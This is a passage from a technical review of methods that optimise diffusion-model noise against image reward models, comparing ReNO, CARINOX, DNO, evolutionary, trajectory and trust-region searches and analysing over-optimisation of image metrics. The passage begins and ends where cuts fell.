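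σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four rewards with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.25 σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.85 σ², and adding more rewards cannot bring it below 0.8 σ². The calculation also overstates the benefit of averaging during a search, because it applies to ordinary images, while a search moves towards images on which the errors are all large and positive.

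In ReNO, CLIPScore uses the same size of CLIP model as PickScore and HPSv2, so the three are likely to make correlated errors. If CLIP's representation loses a detail of an image, such as which object is on the left, further training on preferences may not recover it, and then none of the three rewards can detect a mistake in that detail. The results in the table fit this explanation, because using all three CLIP-based rewards gave only slightly better adherence than HPSv2 alone, whereas adding ImageReward improved adherence a lot. But these tests may be biased towards ImageReward, which weakens the evidence.

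The weights reduce the protection further. With each score rescaled so that its usual range runs from 0 to 1, ImageReward has a weight of 4, CLIPScore and HPSv2 have 1 each, and PickScore has 0.5. ImageReward therefore has over 60 per cent of the total weight. Even if the rewards' errors were unrelated and equally large on this scale, averaging with these weights would leave 43 per cent of a single reward's error variance, compared with 25 per cent for equal weights. If a flaw raised ImageReward's score by a tenth of its range, the other three scores would each have to fall by 16 per cent of their ranges to cancel it. Averaging ranks, as Ma and colleagues did, limits the influence of any one reward more tightly, but ranks have no useful gradient.

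In the most direct test for over-optimisation, Eyring and colleagues left one reward out of the search and then measured it. On SD-Turbo, the search without HPSv2 still raised HPSv2 for 94.7 per cent of images. This is weak evidence of real improvement because two of the remaining rewards use the same type of CLIP model as HPSv2. Leaving out ImageReward is a harder test because none of the remaining rewards uses BLIP, and ImageReward still rose for 90.3 per cent of images on SD-Turbo and 81.0 per cent on SDXL-Turbo. Together with the user study, these results make widespread over-optimisation unlikely within 50 rounds, but they don't show what the same combination of rewards would do after 500.

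After the search, PixArt-α DMD had the highest reward scores of the three generators in this check, but it did worse than the other two on GenEval and on the colour test. This is a sign that the combined reward had begun to fail as a measure of which generator was better. It isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the search still improved PixArt-α DMD's images on both benchmarks.

### CARINOX: refining several starting noises

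ReNO follows the gradient from a single starting noise and can get stuck if that noise is poor. CARINOX draws five noises, refines each for 50 rounds and keeps the image with the highest total reward. It retains ReNO's length penalty but clips the gradient of each reward separately. Kasaei and colleagues measured an average gradient length of 39 for one reward and 2.4 for another in the first round, so the larger gradient would have determined the direction of a simple sum. In their examples without separate clipping, the animals look waxy and the fruit has unnatural colours, even though the objects match the prompt.

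Kasaei and colleagues also chose their rewards more systematically. They measured how well 12 metrics agreed with existing human ratings of images in eight categories of prompt, such as colour, number and position. No metric was best in every category. The DA Score, which is computed by asking a vision-language model whether each object has the right attributes, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the ratings for colour but only 0.30 for positions in depth. CLIPScore and PickScore were not among the best three in any category. Kasaei and colleagues kept the four metrics that were most often in the top three: ImageReward, HPS (the forerunner of HPSv2), the DA Score and the VQA Score, which also relies on questions about the image.

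Despite the "category-aware" in its title, CARINOX weights these four equally for every prompt. Weighting them by category changed the average result by at most 0.005. The procedure is limited because the rated images were ordinary output from older systems. A metric may agree with people on such images and still have flaws that only a strong search will find.

The table shows the average over the eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark above.

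| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo | PixArt-α DMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.355 |
| ReNO, 1 noise × 50 rounds | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.488 |
| Exploration alone (best-of-N) | 0.468 | 0.498 | 0.436 |
| Refinement alone, 1 noise × 50 rounds | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Both, 2 noises × 25 rounds | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Both, 5 noises × 50 rounds | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.578 |

Refinement contributed far more than exploration, but the comparison is probably unequal, because exploration scored only a tenth as many images if it used the default of five noises. At an equal budget of 50 images, refining two noises for 25 rounds each did no better than refining one noise for 50 rounds. The full method's advantage on this benchmark was only about 0.02, and it therefore came from using five times as much compute.

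Seven students also rated images for 200 prompts, and Kasaei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For SD-Turbo, the average was 0.46 without a search, 0.62 with ReNO, 0.67 with refinement alone and 0.75 with both. The extra noises made a bigger difference in these ratings.

The better rewards seem to matter less outside the benchmark Kasaei and colleagues used to select them. On GenEval, refinement alone scored the same as ReNO (0.62 on SD-Turbo and 0.65 on SDXL-Turbo), while the full method scored 0.65 and 0.68. Part of the larger gain on T2I-CompBench++ may come from the DA Score, which uses much the same kind of question as the benchmark's tests for colour, shape and texture.

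CARINOX also moved the images further from real photographs. FID on a standard photo collection was 8.09 for SD-Turbo, 10.12 with ReNO and 12.93 with CARINOX. Kasaei and colleagues call the loss minimal, and FID is a better measure of drift than of quality. But their raters judged mainly whether the image contained the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt, so an image could get the top rating and still look less natural than the starting image.

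## Direct Noise Optimization: gradient ascent through a full sampler

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which Tang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, follows the gradient back through all 50 steps of an ordinary sampler, whereas ReNO uses one-step generators to avoid such a long chain of derivatives. DNO can therefore improve images from a standard model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used in nearly all of their experiments. It adjusts both the starting noise and the noise that a stochastic sampler adds during sampling.

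### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

One step of stochastic DDIM (η = 1) turns a partly denoised image x_t into a slightly cleaner one:

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε(x_t) + σ_t z_t

Here ε(x_t) is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, z_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and a_t, b_t and σ_t are fixed numbers. After the last step, the reward model scores the finished image and the calculation runs backwards. If g_{t−1} is the gradient of the score with respect to x_{t−1}, the chain rule gives

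gradient for z_t = σ_t g_{t−1}

g_t = a_t g_{t−1} + b_t J_tᵀ g_{t−1}

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of the network's estimate. The first line gives the direction in which to change the noise added at this step, and the second carries the gradient back to the noisier image before it. After 50 repetitions the gradient reaches the starting noise, and Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, updates all the noise arrays together.

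For a 512 × 512 image, each noise array in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 entries. DNO adjusts one starting array and 50 added ones, a total of 835,584 numbers, which is about 51 times as many as ReNO adjusts on SD-Turbo.

To save memory, DNO uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few results, such as the partly denoised images between steps, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one extra forward run of the sampler per update. Tang and colleagues report using about 15 GB of memory with simple rewards such as brightness and about 20 GB with learned rewards.

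Running time is harder to reduce. Generating an ordinary image took 2 seconds on an A800 GPU, while the searches took 1 to 10 minutes per image. In 10 minutes, the same GPU could generate about 300 ordinary images, enough for a large best-of-N search.

### What the extra noise arrays contribute

Tang and colleagues found that the score rose faster when they optimised all the noise than when they optimised only the starting noise of a deterministic sampler. This happened in both a two-dimensional toy model and Stable Diffusion with the Aesthetic Score, and they attribute it to finer control over the image. Shorter gradient paths probably help too. Noise added near the end of sampling affects the image through only a few remaining steps, so its gradient avoids most of the stretching and shrinking that makes long chains difficult to optimise.

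The larger search is guaranteed to be able to do at least as well because some choice of added noise reproduces the deterministic sampler. That noise is the network's own estimate, which in most steps is scaled down to a fraction of the typical length of a Gaussian array. This makes it atypical, so the guarantee no longer applies once the search penalizes atypical noise, as DNO's later version does.

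Tang and colleagues also prove that the average reward rises with every update if the steps are small enough. Suppose that the gradient of the score changes by at most L times the distance moved in noise space. A gradient step of size ℓ then raises the average reward by at least

(ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × (average squared length of the gradient)

which is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero everywhere. They interpret this as sampling from an improved distribution. However, the improvement is only in the reward. The search stops when the image reaches a local peak of the reward, when changing the noise no longer changes the image, or when no change that the generator can make would raise the score. None of these conditions requires the image to be good.

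### Out-of-distribution reward hacking

In the toy model, the generator had learned to produce points in a ring between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the origin. Tang and colleagues used a reward that peaked at (1.4, 1.4), about 2 units from the origin and well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking.

The paper's example with real images is the black duck that turned white under a brightness reward. The duck changed gradually, and by about step 20 of 50 it looked blue. By then the noise was already extremely improbable by the measure described below. Ideally, the search would have kept the duck black and brightened the rest of the picture.

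Tang and colleagues blame such failures on atypical noise. They tested this without any reward by building atypical noise arrays by hand. An array of all zeros produced an image with nothing recognisable in it, and an array made by repeating one quarter of its entries four times produced a poor image.

These tests show that atypical noise is enough to ruin an image, but not that it accounts for every failure. The white duck is a recognisable picture of the wrong thing, so the reward may have outweighed the prompt. *MIRA* argues that keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't guarantee that the images stay close to theirs. It also reports measurements of DNO's drift and human judgements of DNO's images.

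### A probability test for noise

An array of 16,384 ones passes a test of its Euclidean norm, because its norm is exactly the typical 128. It fails a test of its mean, because its entries average 1 instead of 0. But an array that alternates between +1 and −1 passes both tests, because it has the same norm and a mean of 0.

Grouping the entries in pairs reveals the pattern. Every pair in the alternating array is (+1, −1), so the average pair is too. In typical noise, the average pair is close to (0, 0). The two members of a pair are also uncorrelated in typical noise, whereas in the alternating array each is always the negative of the other.

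Tang and colleagues turn this kind of check into a probability. They divide an array of n entries into m blocks of k entries each, z_1 to z_m, and calculate

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖

M₁ is the length of the average block. M₂ measures how far the blocks' second moments are from the identity matrix I, which is what independent entries with variance 1 would give on average. For Gaussian noise, standard concentration inequalities limit the probability of values this large:

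p₁ = min{2 exp(−m M₁²/(2k)), 1}

p₂ = min{2 exp(−(m/2) · max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}²), 1}

These are upper bounds on the probabilities, so a value of 1 means that the test found nothing unusual.

For the array of ones with k = 2, there are 8,192 blocks and the average block is (1, 1), so M₁² = 2. The bound p₁ is 2 exp(−8,192 × 2/4) = 2 exp(−4,096), or about 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹. The alternating array gives the same result because its average block has the same norm. But with blocks of one entry, the alternating array's M₁ and M₂ are both zero and both bounds equal 1.

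The table gives the smaller of the two bounds for four arrays of 16,384 entries.

| Array | Blocks of one | Blocks of two, original order | Blocks of two, after a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draw | usually 1 | usually 1 | usually 1 |
| All ones | 10⁻³⁵⁵⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ |
| All zeros | 10⁻⁵⁸⁷ | 10⁻²⁸² | 10⁻²⁸² |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ | usually 1 |

### What random shuffling adds and removes

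The last column matters because DNO shuffles the entries before testing them. The reasoning is that a Gaussian array is equally likely in any order, so if the test fails for some order, the original array is suspicious too. Tang and colleagues define an indicator P(z) as the smallest bound found over 100 random shuffles. For the search itself they use an average, which changes more smoothly, and maximise

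R(F(z)) + γ × average over shuffles of (log p₁ + log p₂)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this version Probability-Regularized Noise Optimization. The logarithm turns the tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. With γ = 1, the penalty for the array of ones would be about 4,745, while an ordinary draw would have a penalty close to zero. The penalty therefore has little effect until the noise starts to look unusual.

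But random shuffling also breaks up the pattern that the pairs exposed. After a shuffle, a +1 in the alternating array is about as likely to share a pair with another +1 as with a −1, so the array usually passes again. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the penalty is exactly the same for an array and any rearrangement of it. Sorting the entries of a typical draw from smallest to largest, or arranging them to form a picture, would not change the penalty.

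Hwang and colleagues say the method captures dependence between entries, which penalties on length do not. The covariance test does this when the entries stay in a fixed order, but averaging over shuffles mostly constrains the overall mean and variance. Tang and colleagues found a low P(z) for the array made of four repeated quarters, which is consistent with this because the array's mean tends to be twice as far from zero as usual, and shuffling doesn't change the mean.

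This limitation may matter less in practice than the formula implies. In *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, Chang, Lascheit and colleagues (2026) mixed an encoded picture of a cake with noise and used several penalties to make the array more Gaussian. To measure the remaining structure, they averaged the array down to a quarter of its resolution and calculated how far the distribution of its values diverged from a Gaussian. With ReNO's length penalty, this divergence barely changed, going from 1.29 to 1.33. The penalty from Hwang and colleagues, which also uses random shuffles, reduced it to 0.014, about the same as for true noise (0.015). This is possibly because each update uses new shuffles, and the random differences between them gradually disturb the pattern even though the average penalty doesn't depend on it. The comparison didn't include DNO's regulariser, which averages over 100 shuffles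 per update, and this averaging would weaken such an effect.

### Brightness and darkness, with and without the penalty

The main test of the regulariser used prompts that contradict the reward. Tang and colleagues asked for a black animal, chosen at random from a list, while maximising brightness, and for a white animal while maximising darkness. They averaged results over 1,000 random seeds and used CLIPScore, which the search didn't optimise, to check whether the image still matched the prompt.

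With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched the prompt much better throughout the search. P(z) and CLIPScore tended to fall together, which supports using P(z) as a warning sign.

Tang and colleagues compared images with almost the same reward from searches with and without the penalty, to test whether the penalty preserves the prompt only by slowing the search and so changing the image less. In the results for "black rabbit", for example, the animals from the search without the penalty were more likely to have the wrong colour at equal reward. They also conclude from the curves that stopping the unpenalised search early could not fully reproduce the penalty's benefit. Matching images by reward gives better evidence than comparing them after the same number of steps, though the matched images are a few selected examples.

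They then varied the settings in the darkness test. Blocks of 2 or 10 entries worked better than blocks of 1, which they attribute to the covariance test. This may not be the reason, because changing the block size also changes the strength of the penalty. Blocks of 100 worked poorly, probably because there are fewer of them and the bounds become looser. Increasing γ kept the images closer to the prompt but slowed the search, and they recommend tuning γ on a few samples for each reward and type of prompt.

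Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, with prompts of the form "A photo of a white [animal]" and a reward for darkness. They compared their own penalty with earlier ones. Theirs is computed on pairs of neighbouring entries without shuffling, at the original resolution and two coarser ones, so it depends directly on how the entries are arranged. The searches did not use the scores in the last two columns.

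| Penalty | Brightness (lower is the target) | HPSv2 (cosine) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.504 | 0.306 | 1.179 |
| None | 0.021 | 0.110 | −2.275 |
| Length, as in ReNO | 0.008 | 0.110 | −2.119 |
| Moments and frequency spectrum (Hwang and colleagues) | 0.228 | 0.287 | 0.925 |
| Neighbouring pairs (Chang and colleagues) | 0.270 | 0.298 | 1.038 |

The length penalty gave almost no protection. The last two penalties kept the other scores close to their original values, but the images also darkened much less. The comparison therefore can't show whether these penalties protect better or just weaken the search. It does show that a noise array of about the right length can still produce an image that has lost almost everything described in the prompt.

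### Learned rewards

For the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, Tang and colleagues optimised one score at a time and checked the other two. They reduced γ from 1 to 0.1 because over-optimisation seemed less likely with these rewards. P(z) fell much more slowly than it had with brightness. When the Aesthetic Score was the target, the penalty did not significantly affect how fast that score rose, and it prevented the declines in HPSv2 and PickScore that occurred without it. All three scores derive from CLIP, so this check could miss flaws they share.

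Tang and colleagues suggest that the Aesthetic Score penalises images outside the generator's usual range, but other results make this doubtful as a general rule. When Chang and colleagues maximised the score on SDXL-Turbo without a penalty, it rose from 5.44 to 7.98 while ImageReward fell from 0.82 to −0.95 and the colours became oversaturated. Hwang and colleagues had seen a similar decline on a one-step FLUX model. The damage from an unpenalised search probably depends as much on the generator, the learning rate and the number of steps as on the reward.

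The next table compares penalized DNO with three methods that change the generator's weights. AlignProp uses the gradient of the reward, DDPO uses reinforcement learning, and SPIN trains on a fixed set of preferences. Dashes mark results that Tang and colleagues don't give, and HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 s per image | 5.37 | 27.8 | 21.11 |
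| DNO | 1 min per image | 5.75 | 28.5 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 min per image | 7.20 | 30.3 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 min per image | 8.59 | 32.4 | 25.13 |
| DNO | 10 min per image | 10.68 | 35.4 | 25.16 |
| SPIN | about 20 h of training | 6.25 | 27.6 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | about 56 h of training | 7.18 | 28.7 | – |
| AlignProp | about 12 h of training | 8.94 | 33.0 | – |

DNO scored highest on all three rewards without training, but it saves time only for small numbers of images. After 72 searches of 10 minutes each, DNO has used as much GPU time as AlignProp's training, and the fine-tuned model can then produce images at ordinary speed. Tang and colleagues took the fine-tuning results from the original papers, so the test conditions may differ.

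The clearest sign of over-optimisation is the Aesthetic Score of 10.68. That network was trained on human ratings capped at 10, so it is extrapolating beyond any rating it learned from. The 7.6-point increase in HPSv2 is also suspiciously large, since about one point separated Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the best generator in Wu and colleagues' comparison on animation-style prompts. PickScore, by contrast, barely rose in the last five minutes.

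Images with scores this high may be excellent, but the scores can't establish that. Tang and colleagues show attractive examples but did not ask people to compare the results. Spectral Evolution Search later reran DNO with PickScore as the target and compared it with other searches.

### Rewards without a derivative

The backward pass needs the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, which JPEG compressibility and reward models that return only a score don't provide. Tang and colleagues tested three ways of estimating this gradient.

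ZO-SGD, a standard optimisation method, treats the sampler and the reward as a single black box. It adds small random changes to the noise, generates a new image for each, and averages the changes, weighted by how much each one raised the score. It needs no backward pass, but its estimates are poor in a space this large. With 16 random changes and 835,584 numbers to adjust, the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about √(16/835,584) = 0.004.

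The second method, Hybrid-1, estimates only the reward's gradient, because the sampler's derivative can still be computed exactly. It adds random noise to the finished image, estimates the gradient from the changes in score, and passes this estimate back through the sampler. Its weakness is that the reward model must score noisy images, which it may not have been trained to do.

Hybrid-2 makes the changes in the noise instead, so that every image it scores is one the generator has produced. If x = F(z) is the current image and x_i = F(z + μξ_i) is the image from a slightly changed noise, the estimate averages

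(R(x_i) − R(x)) · (x_i − x)

over several random changes ξ_i and then goes back through the sampler. Images that improve the score pull the estimate towards them, and images that lower it push the estimate away.

Tang and colleagues describe this average as approximately proportional to the reward's gradient. For small μ, a first-order expansion gives μ² J Jᵀ ∇R, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. This weights the reward's gradient towards image changes the generator makes easily. After the backward pass, the average update still points uphill, since its inner product with the true gradient g = Jᵀ∇R is μ²‖Jg‖², which can't be negative. The weighting may be useful if it discourages image changes the generator would rarely make.

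To make the comparison fair, Tang and colleagues chose the number of random changes so that estimating the gradient took about the same time for each method: 16 for ZO-SGD, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2. One update therefore takes 17, 9 or 5 reward evaluations, including one for the unchanged image. Hybrid-2 also generates four extra images and runs the backward pass, so reward evaluations are only part of the computation in each of its updates.

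The experiments used two rewards, JPEG compressibility and the Aesthetic Score with its gradient withheld. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and reached the highest final score on both. ZO-SGD was the slowest, and its scores varied so much that the plots show its best score so far instead of its current one. Hybrid-1 did badly on the Aesthetic Score, as expected if the scoring network can't judge noisy images.

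None of these runs used the probability penalty, and Tang and colleagues report only the target reward's scores for them. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently each method raises its target, but not whether searching with estimated gradients damages images less than searching with exact ones. Optimising the Aesthetic Score took far more steps with estimated gradients than with the true gradient. They also had to cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 when using estimated gradients, because the search could otherwise diverge.

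## Evolutionary, trajectory and trust-region search: stronger methods without gradients

Like best-of-N, three later methods need only scores, but they build new candidates from the best earlier ones and can reach higher scores. They still over-optimised the reward, even without gradients. With rewards that ignore the prompt, two of them sometimes produced blank or nearly blank pictures, and the third has produced high-scoring images that miss the main point of the prompt.

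### Evolutionary search

Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested two families of evolutionary algorithm on the starting noise. The first is the genetic algorithm, which works roughly like this:

1. Draw 16 Gaussian noises, turn each into an image and score it.
2. Choose parents from among them, favouring high scores.
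3. Combine pairs of parents. Each entry of the child comes from one parent or the other at random.
4. Add a small random change to the children (a mutation), score them and return to step 2.

Step 3, called uniform crossover, keeps the noise typical of a Gaussian draw. If the parents are independent Gaussian draws, the child is also a Gaussian draw, because each of its entries is an independent draw from the same bell curve. Averaging the parents would instead make the noise about 30 per cent too short. The proof that the child is Gaussian no longer applies once the population consists of selected relatives, but a child's squared length is still on average the mean of its parents', so the noise does not tend to shrink.

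Mutation lengthens the noise vector. Jajal and colleagues used mutations with a standard deviation of about 0.1, each of which adds about 1 per cent to the squared length if it changes every entry. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, fifteen rounds of this would increase the length from 128 to about 137, whereas almost all Gaussian draws have lengths between 125 and 131. Jajal and colleagues warn that larger mutations lead to poor images.

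The second family is the evolution strategy, here SNES and PGPE. These algorithms keep a bell-shaped search distribution instead of a population. They draw candidates from it, then adjust its centre and spread towards the candidates that scored well. Jajal and colleagues found that starting from the ordinary noise distribution, centred on zero with variance 1, led to noise of the wrong length and bad images after a few updates. They solved this by centring a narrow distribution on a single sample of ordinary noise.

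### Rotating one noise instead of searching for a new one

Jajal and colleagues also tried a second search space. They kept one noise z fixed and searched for a transformation Az + b to apply to it, where A is a matrix and b is an array of shifts. If A is orthonormal, meaning that AᵀA is the identity matrix, it can only rotate or reflect the noise, so

‖Az‖² = zᵀAᵀAz = zᵀz = ‖z‖²

and the length stays exactly the same as long as b is zero. The algorithm adjusts an ordinary matrix, and a standard procedure called QR decomposition extracts an orthonormal one from it.

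By itself, this would be a weak safeguard, because a rotation of all 16,384 entries can turn z into any other array of the same length, including one whose entries are all equal. But to save computation, Jajal and colleagues applied the decomposition only to the channels. The noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has four numbers at each of 64 × 64 positions, so a 4 × 4 matrix mixes the four numbers in the same way at every position. Mixing four patternless channels this way cannot create a pattern across the image. Tang and colleagues' mean and covariance tests, with the four numbers at each position as a block, would give exactly the same values before and after the rotation.

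The drawback is a very small search space. A rotation in four dimensions has only six free parameters, compared with 16,384 for the noise itself.

### Scores, memory and time

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 200 DrawBench prompts. The gradient-free searches ran for 15 rounds of 16 candidates, or 240 images per prompt. A separate set of searches targeted the score in each column below, and the values are averages for the best image found. CLIP scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

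| Method | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv2 | JPEG size (kB, lower is the target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.41 | 37.1 | 0.301 | 66.9 |
| Zero-order search | 1.46 | 37.6 | 0.304 | 53.3 |
| DNO | 0.71 | 26.2 | 0.286 | 94.6 |
| CoSyNE (genetic), noise | 1.61 | 38.8 | 0.310 | 39.5 |
| SNES, noise | 1.39 | 38.1 | 0.300 | 71.3 |
| PGPE, noise | 1.26 | 37.1 | 0.299 | 88.3 |
| CoSyNE (genetic), transformation | 1.53 | 38.4 | 0.307 | 38.7 |
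| SNES, transformation | 1.34 | 37.4 | 0.300 | 57.8 |
| PGPE, transformation | 1.28 | 36.9 | 0.300 | 18.3 |

CoSyNE, the genetic algorithm, beat best-of-N and zero-order search on every target. The evolution strategies often did worse than best-of-N. They improved with more rounds, but in a longer test SNES needed more than 15 rounds to overtake zero-order search.

DNO looks poor here, but it followed a single image for 15 steps while the others scored 240 images. Its CLIP score is also well below 32.9, the median for the ordinary images drawn for best-of-N, so 15 steps of optimising CLIP apparently gave worse results than no search. Something was probably wrong with that run, or its scores are not comparable. Jajal and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods do better given enough time.

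The savings in computation are more convincing. Jajal and colleagues report that their searches used 55 to 76 per cent less GPU memory than DNO and were 72 to 80 per cent faster. DNO ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU when it processed 16 images at once. Someone optimising one image at a time would save less memory, since Tang and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 GB for that.

The gains also depended on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3, with a different set of prompts, CoSyNE raised ImageReward to 1.82, compared with 1.75 for zero-order search. On a few-step version of PixArt-α, the two methods scored almost the same, at 1.69 and 1.67.

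### Small files and empty pictures

Among the evolutionary algorithms, PGPE had the lowest ImageReward and CLIP scores but produced by far the smallest JPEG files. Its transformation search reduced the average size to 18.3 kB, compared with a median of about 105 kB for ordinary images. Jajal and colleagues looked at the images and found that many lacked the main content of the prompt. Some were a single colour, and others were too simple to recognise as what the prompt asked for. The researchers call this reward hacking.

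Surprisingly, this happened in the transformation search, which was meant to keep the noise typical, and not when the same algorithm searched the noise directly (88.3 kB). A rotation set by only six numbers seems too limited to leave a picture so empty. The shift b is a more likely cause. If the search could also adjust b, it could add the same offset to large areas of the noise, and the guarantee about length would no longer hold.

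Nothing comparable was found with CoSyNE, although it also cut file sizes by more than half. Its weakness was that the candidates within a run soon became nearly identical, whereas those of SNES stayed more varied. This concerns one search for one prompt, so it doesn't show whether separate searches would also end in similar images. Spectral Evolution Search confines an evolutionary algorithm to the slowly varying part of the noise.

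### Choosing the noise at every step

DNO showed that optimising the noise a stochastic sampler adds at each step gives finer control over the image. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, optimise this noise without gradients. With four candidate noises at each of 18 steps, there are 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, possible sequences. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples such sequences selectively, took 3,888 network evaluations per image in their tests.

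Their cheaper method, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025, treats each step as a separate choice:

1. Draw a random noise for the current step as the pivot.
2. Make four candidates. With probability ε, a candidate is a completely new Gaussian draw. Otherwise it is a random point near the pivot.
3. Take one sampling step with each candidate, estimate the finished image from the result and score the estimate.
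4. Make the best candidate the new pivot, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 rounds.
5. Use the last pivot as the noise for this step and move on to the next.

This is the ε-greedy rule, a standard strategy for gambling on slot machines with unknown odds, in which the player mostly stays with what has worked but sometimes tries something at random. Setting ε = 0 gives zero-order search at every step. A second setting, λ, limits "near the pivot" to a distance of λ√(2d), where √(2d) is the typical distance between two independent draws with d entries. Ramesh and Mardani recommend ε = 0.4 and λ between 0.1 and 0.2.

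They tested the method on a generator of 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures and on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and class probability is a classifier's confidence that the picture shows the requested class.

| Method | Network evaluations | Brightness, ImageNet | Class probability, ImageNet | Brightness, Stable Diffusion | CLIP cosine, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
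| No search | 18 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-4 | 72 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.267 |
| Zero-order search at every step | 1,440 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.269 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 3,888 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.289 |
| ε-greedy | 1,440 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.297 |

The ε-greedy rule ranked first in every test, ahead of even the tree search. But best-of-4 is a weak baseline, because the same compute would have been enough for best-of-80. The evaluation counts for Stable Diffusion are also doubtful, because they match 18 sampling steps, but the paper describes 50.

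Ramesh and Mardani found that new random draws kept scoring higher than local moves at the start of sampling. In the middle steps, where the content of the picture takes shape, local moves scored highest in most of the later rounds. Ramesh and Mardani suggest that the best noises may lie outside the Gaussian distribution, and that reaching them takes many small moves. If so, the method raises the score partly by leaving typical noise.

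### White and single-colour images

In an appendix, Ramesh and Mardani report that at high λ, the search sometimes over-optimised. With the brightness reward, it produced all-white images, and with a reward for small JPEG files, it produced images of a single colour. This happened with zero-order search at every step as well as with the ε-greedy rule.

They explain that a large λ lets the search reach noise far outside the usual distribution. A rough calculation shows how far. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random moves are almost at right angles to each other and to the pivot, so their squared lengths simply add up. If the size of each move is uniform between zero and the limit, and the noise has variance 1, then 20 moves in a row multiply the squared length by

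1 + 40λ²/3

At λ = 0.15, this makes the noise 14 per cent longer than usual, and at λ = 1, the highest setting they tried, almost four times as long. New random draws return the noise to its normal length, which gives the ε-greedy rule some protection that the purely local search lacks.

One of Ramesh and Mardani's two replies to the problem is that it arose only with rewards that ignore the prompt, so the blank images could count as a sign of how well the search works. A white image does have the highest possible brightness, but brightness served here as a stand-in for any objective a user might choose, and a user who asks for a bright picture of a lizard still wants a lizard. The Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt too, and people use it as a real measure of quality. Ramesh and Mardani tried only two rewards that consider the request, CLIP and the ImageNet classifier. In both cases they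 used the same score to guide the search and grade the result, so less obvious over-optimisation would not have shown up.

The recommended λ may be low enough for one generator and too high for another, so the other reply, that lowering λ easily avoids the problem, may not always hold. Lowering λ does not reduce the reward, because average scores collapsed at high λ anyway. But the results in the table come from λ = 0.15, inside the recommended range, and the ImageNet pictures still have an average brightness of 0.98, which makes them almost entirely white, whatever class they were supposed to show. On Stable Diffusion the average was only 0.71.

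The example images show milder versions of the same thing. Ramesh and Mardani chose prompts that conflict with the reward, such as "a black lizard" for brightness, and noticed that the search repeatedly blurred the picture, made it look like a cartoon, or shrank or covered the subject. They present the examples as evidence that the images remain faithful to the prompt, which is fair for some of them but not for those that hide the subject.

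They also argue that search without gradients avoids mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, and they leave measures of variety such as FID to future work. Their own white images are evidence against this argument, as is the loss of variety that Ma and colleagues measured with plain best-of-N. The paper suggests that future versions add a penalty like DNO's, which was designed for gradient-based search.

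### Trust-region search

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, let the search adjust its own step size. For images, it scores 400 candidates per prompt:

1. Draw and score 80 independent noises as a warm-up.
2. Make the 15 best noises the centres of 15 trust regions. A region is a cube around its centre, with a side of length ℓ = 0.8 at first.
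3. Create 20 new candidates by perturbing the centres. For each candidate, pick a random share of the entries (usually between 10 and 90 per cent), change those by random amounts of up to about ℓ/2 either way, and leave the rest alone.
4. Score the candidates. After three successes in a row, a region grows by a factor of 1.5. After three failures in a row, it shrinks by the same factor. A success is a candidate that beats the best score so far in its region.
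5. Move the centres to the 15 best noises found anywhere so far, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 lets more and more regions move to a promising area. In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, this worked better than keeping the regions apart. The method uses a deterministic sampler because it depends on similar noises giving similar images. With a stochastic sampler, which adds its own noise during sampling, the average ImageReward score fell from 1.62 to 1.52.

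The next table gives average scores on DrawBench for searches that targeted each reward. OC-Flow is a gradient-based method, and CMA-ES is an evolution strategy.

| Method | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | HPSv2, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL-Lightning | HPSv2, SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 | 0.246 | 0.50 | 0.262 |
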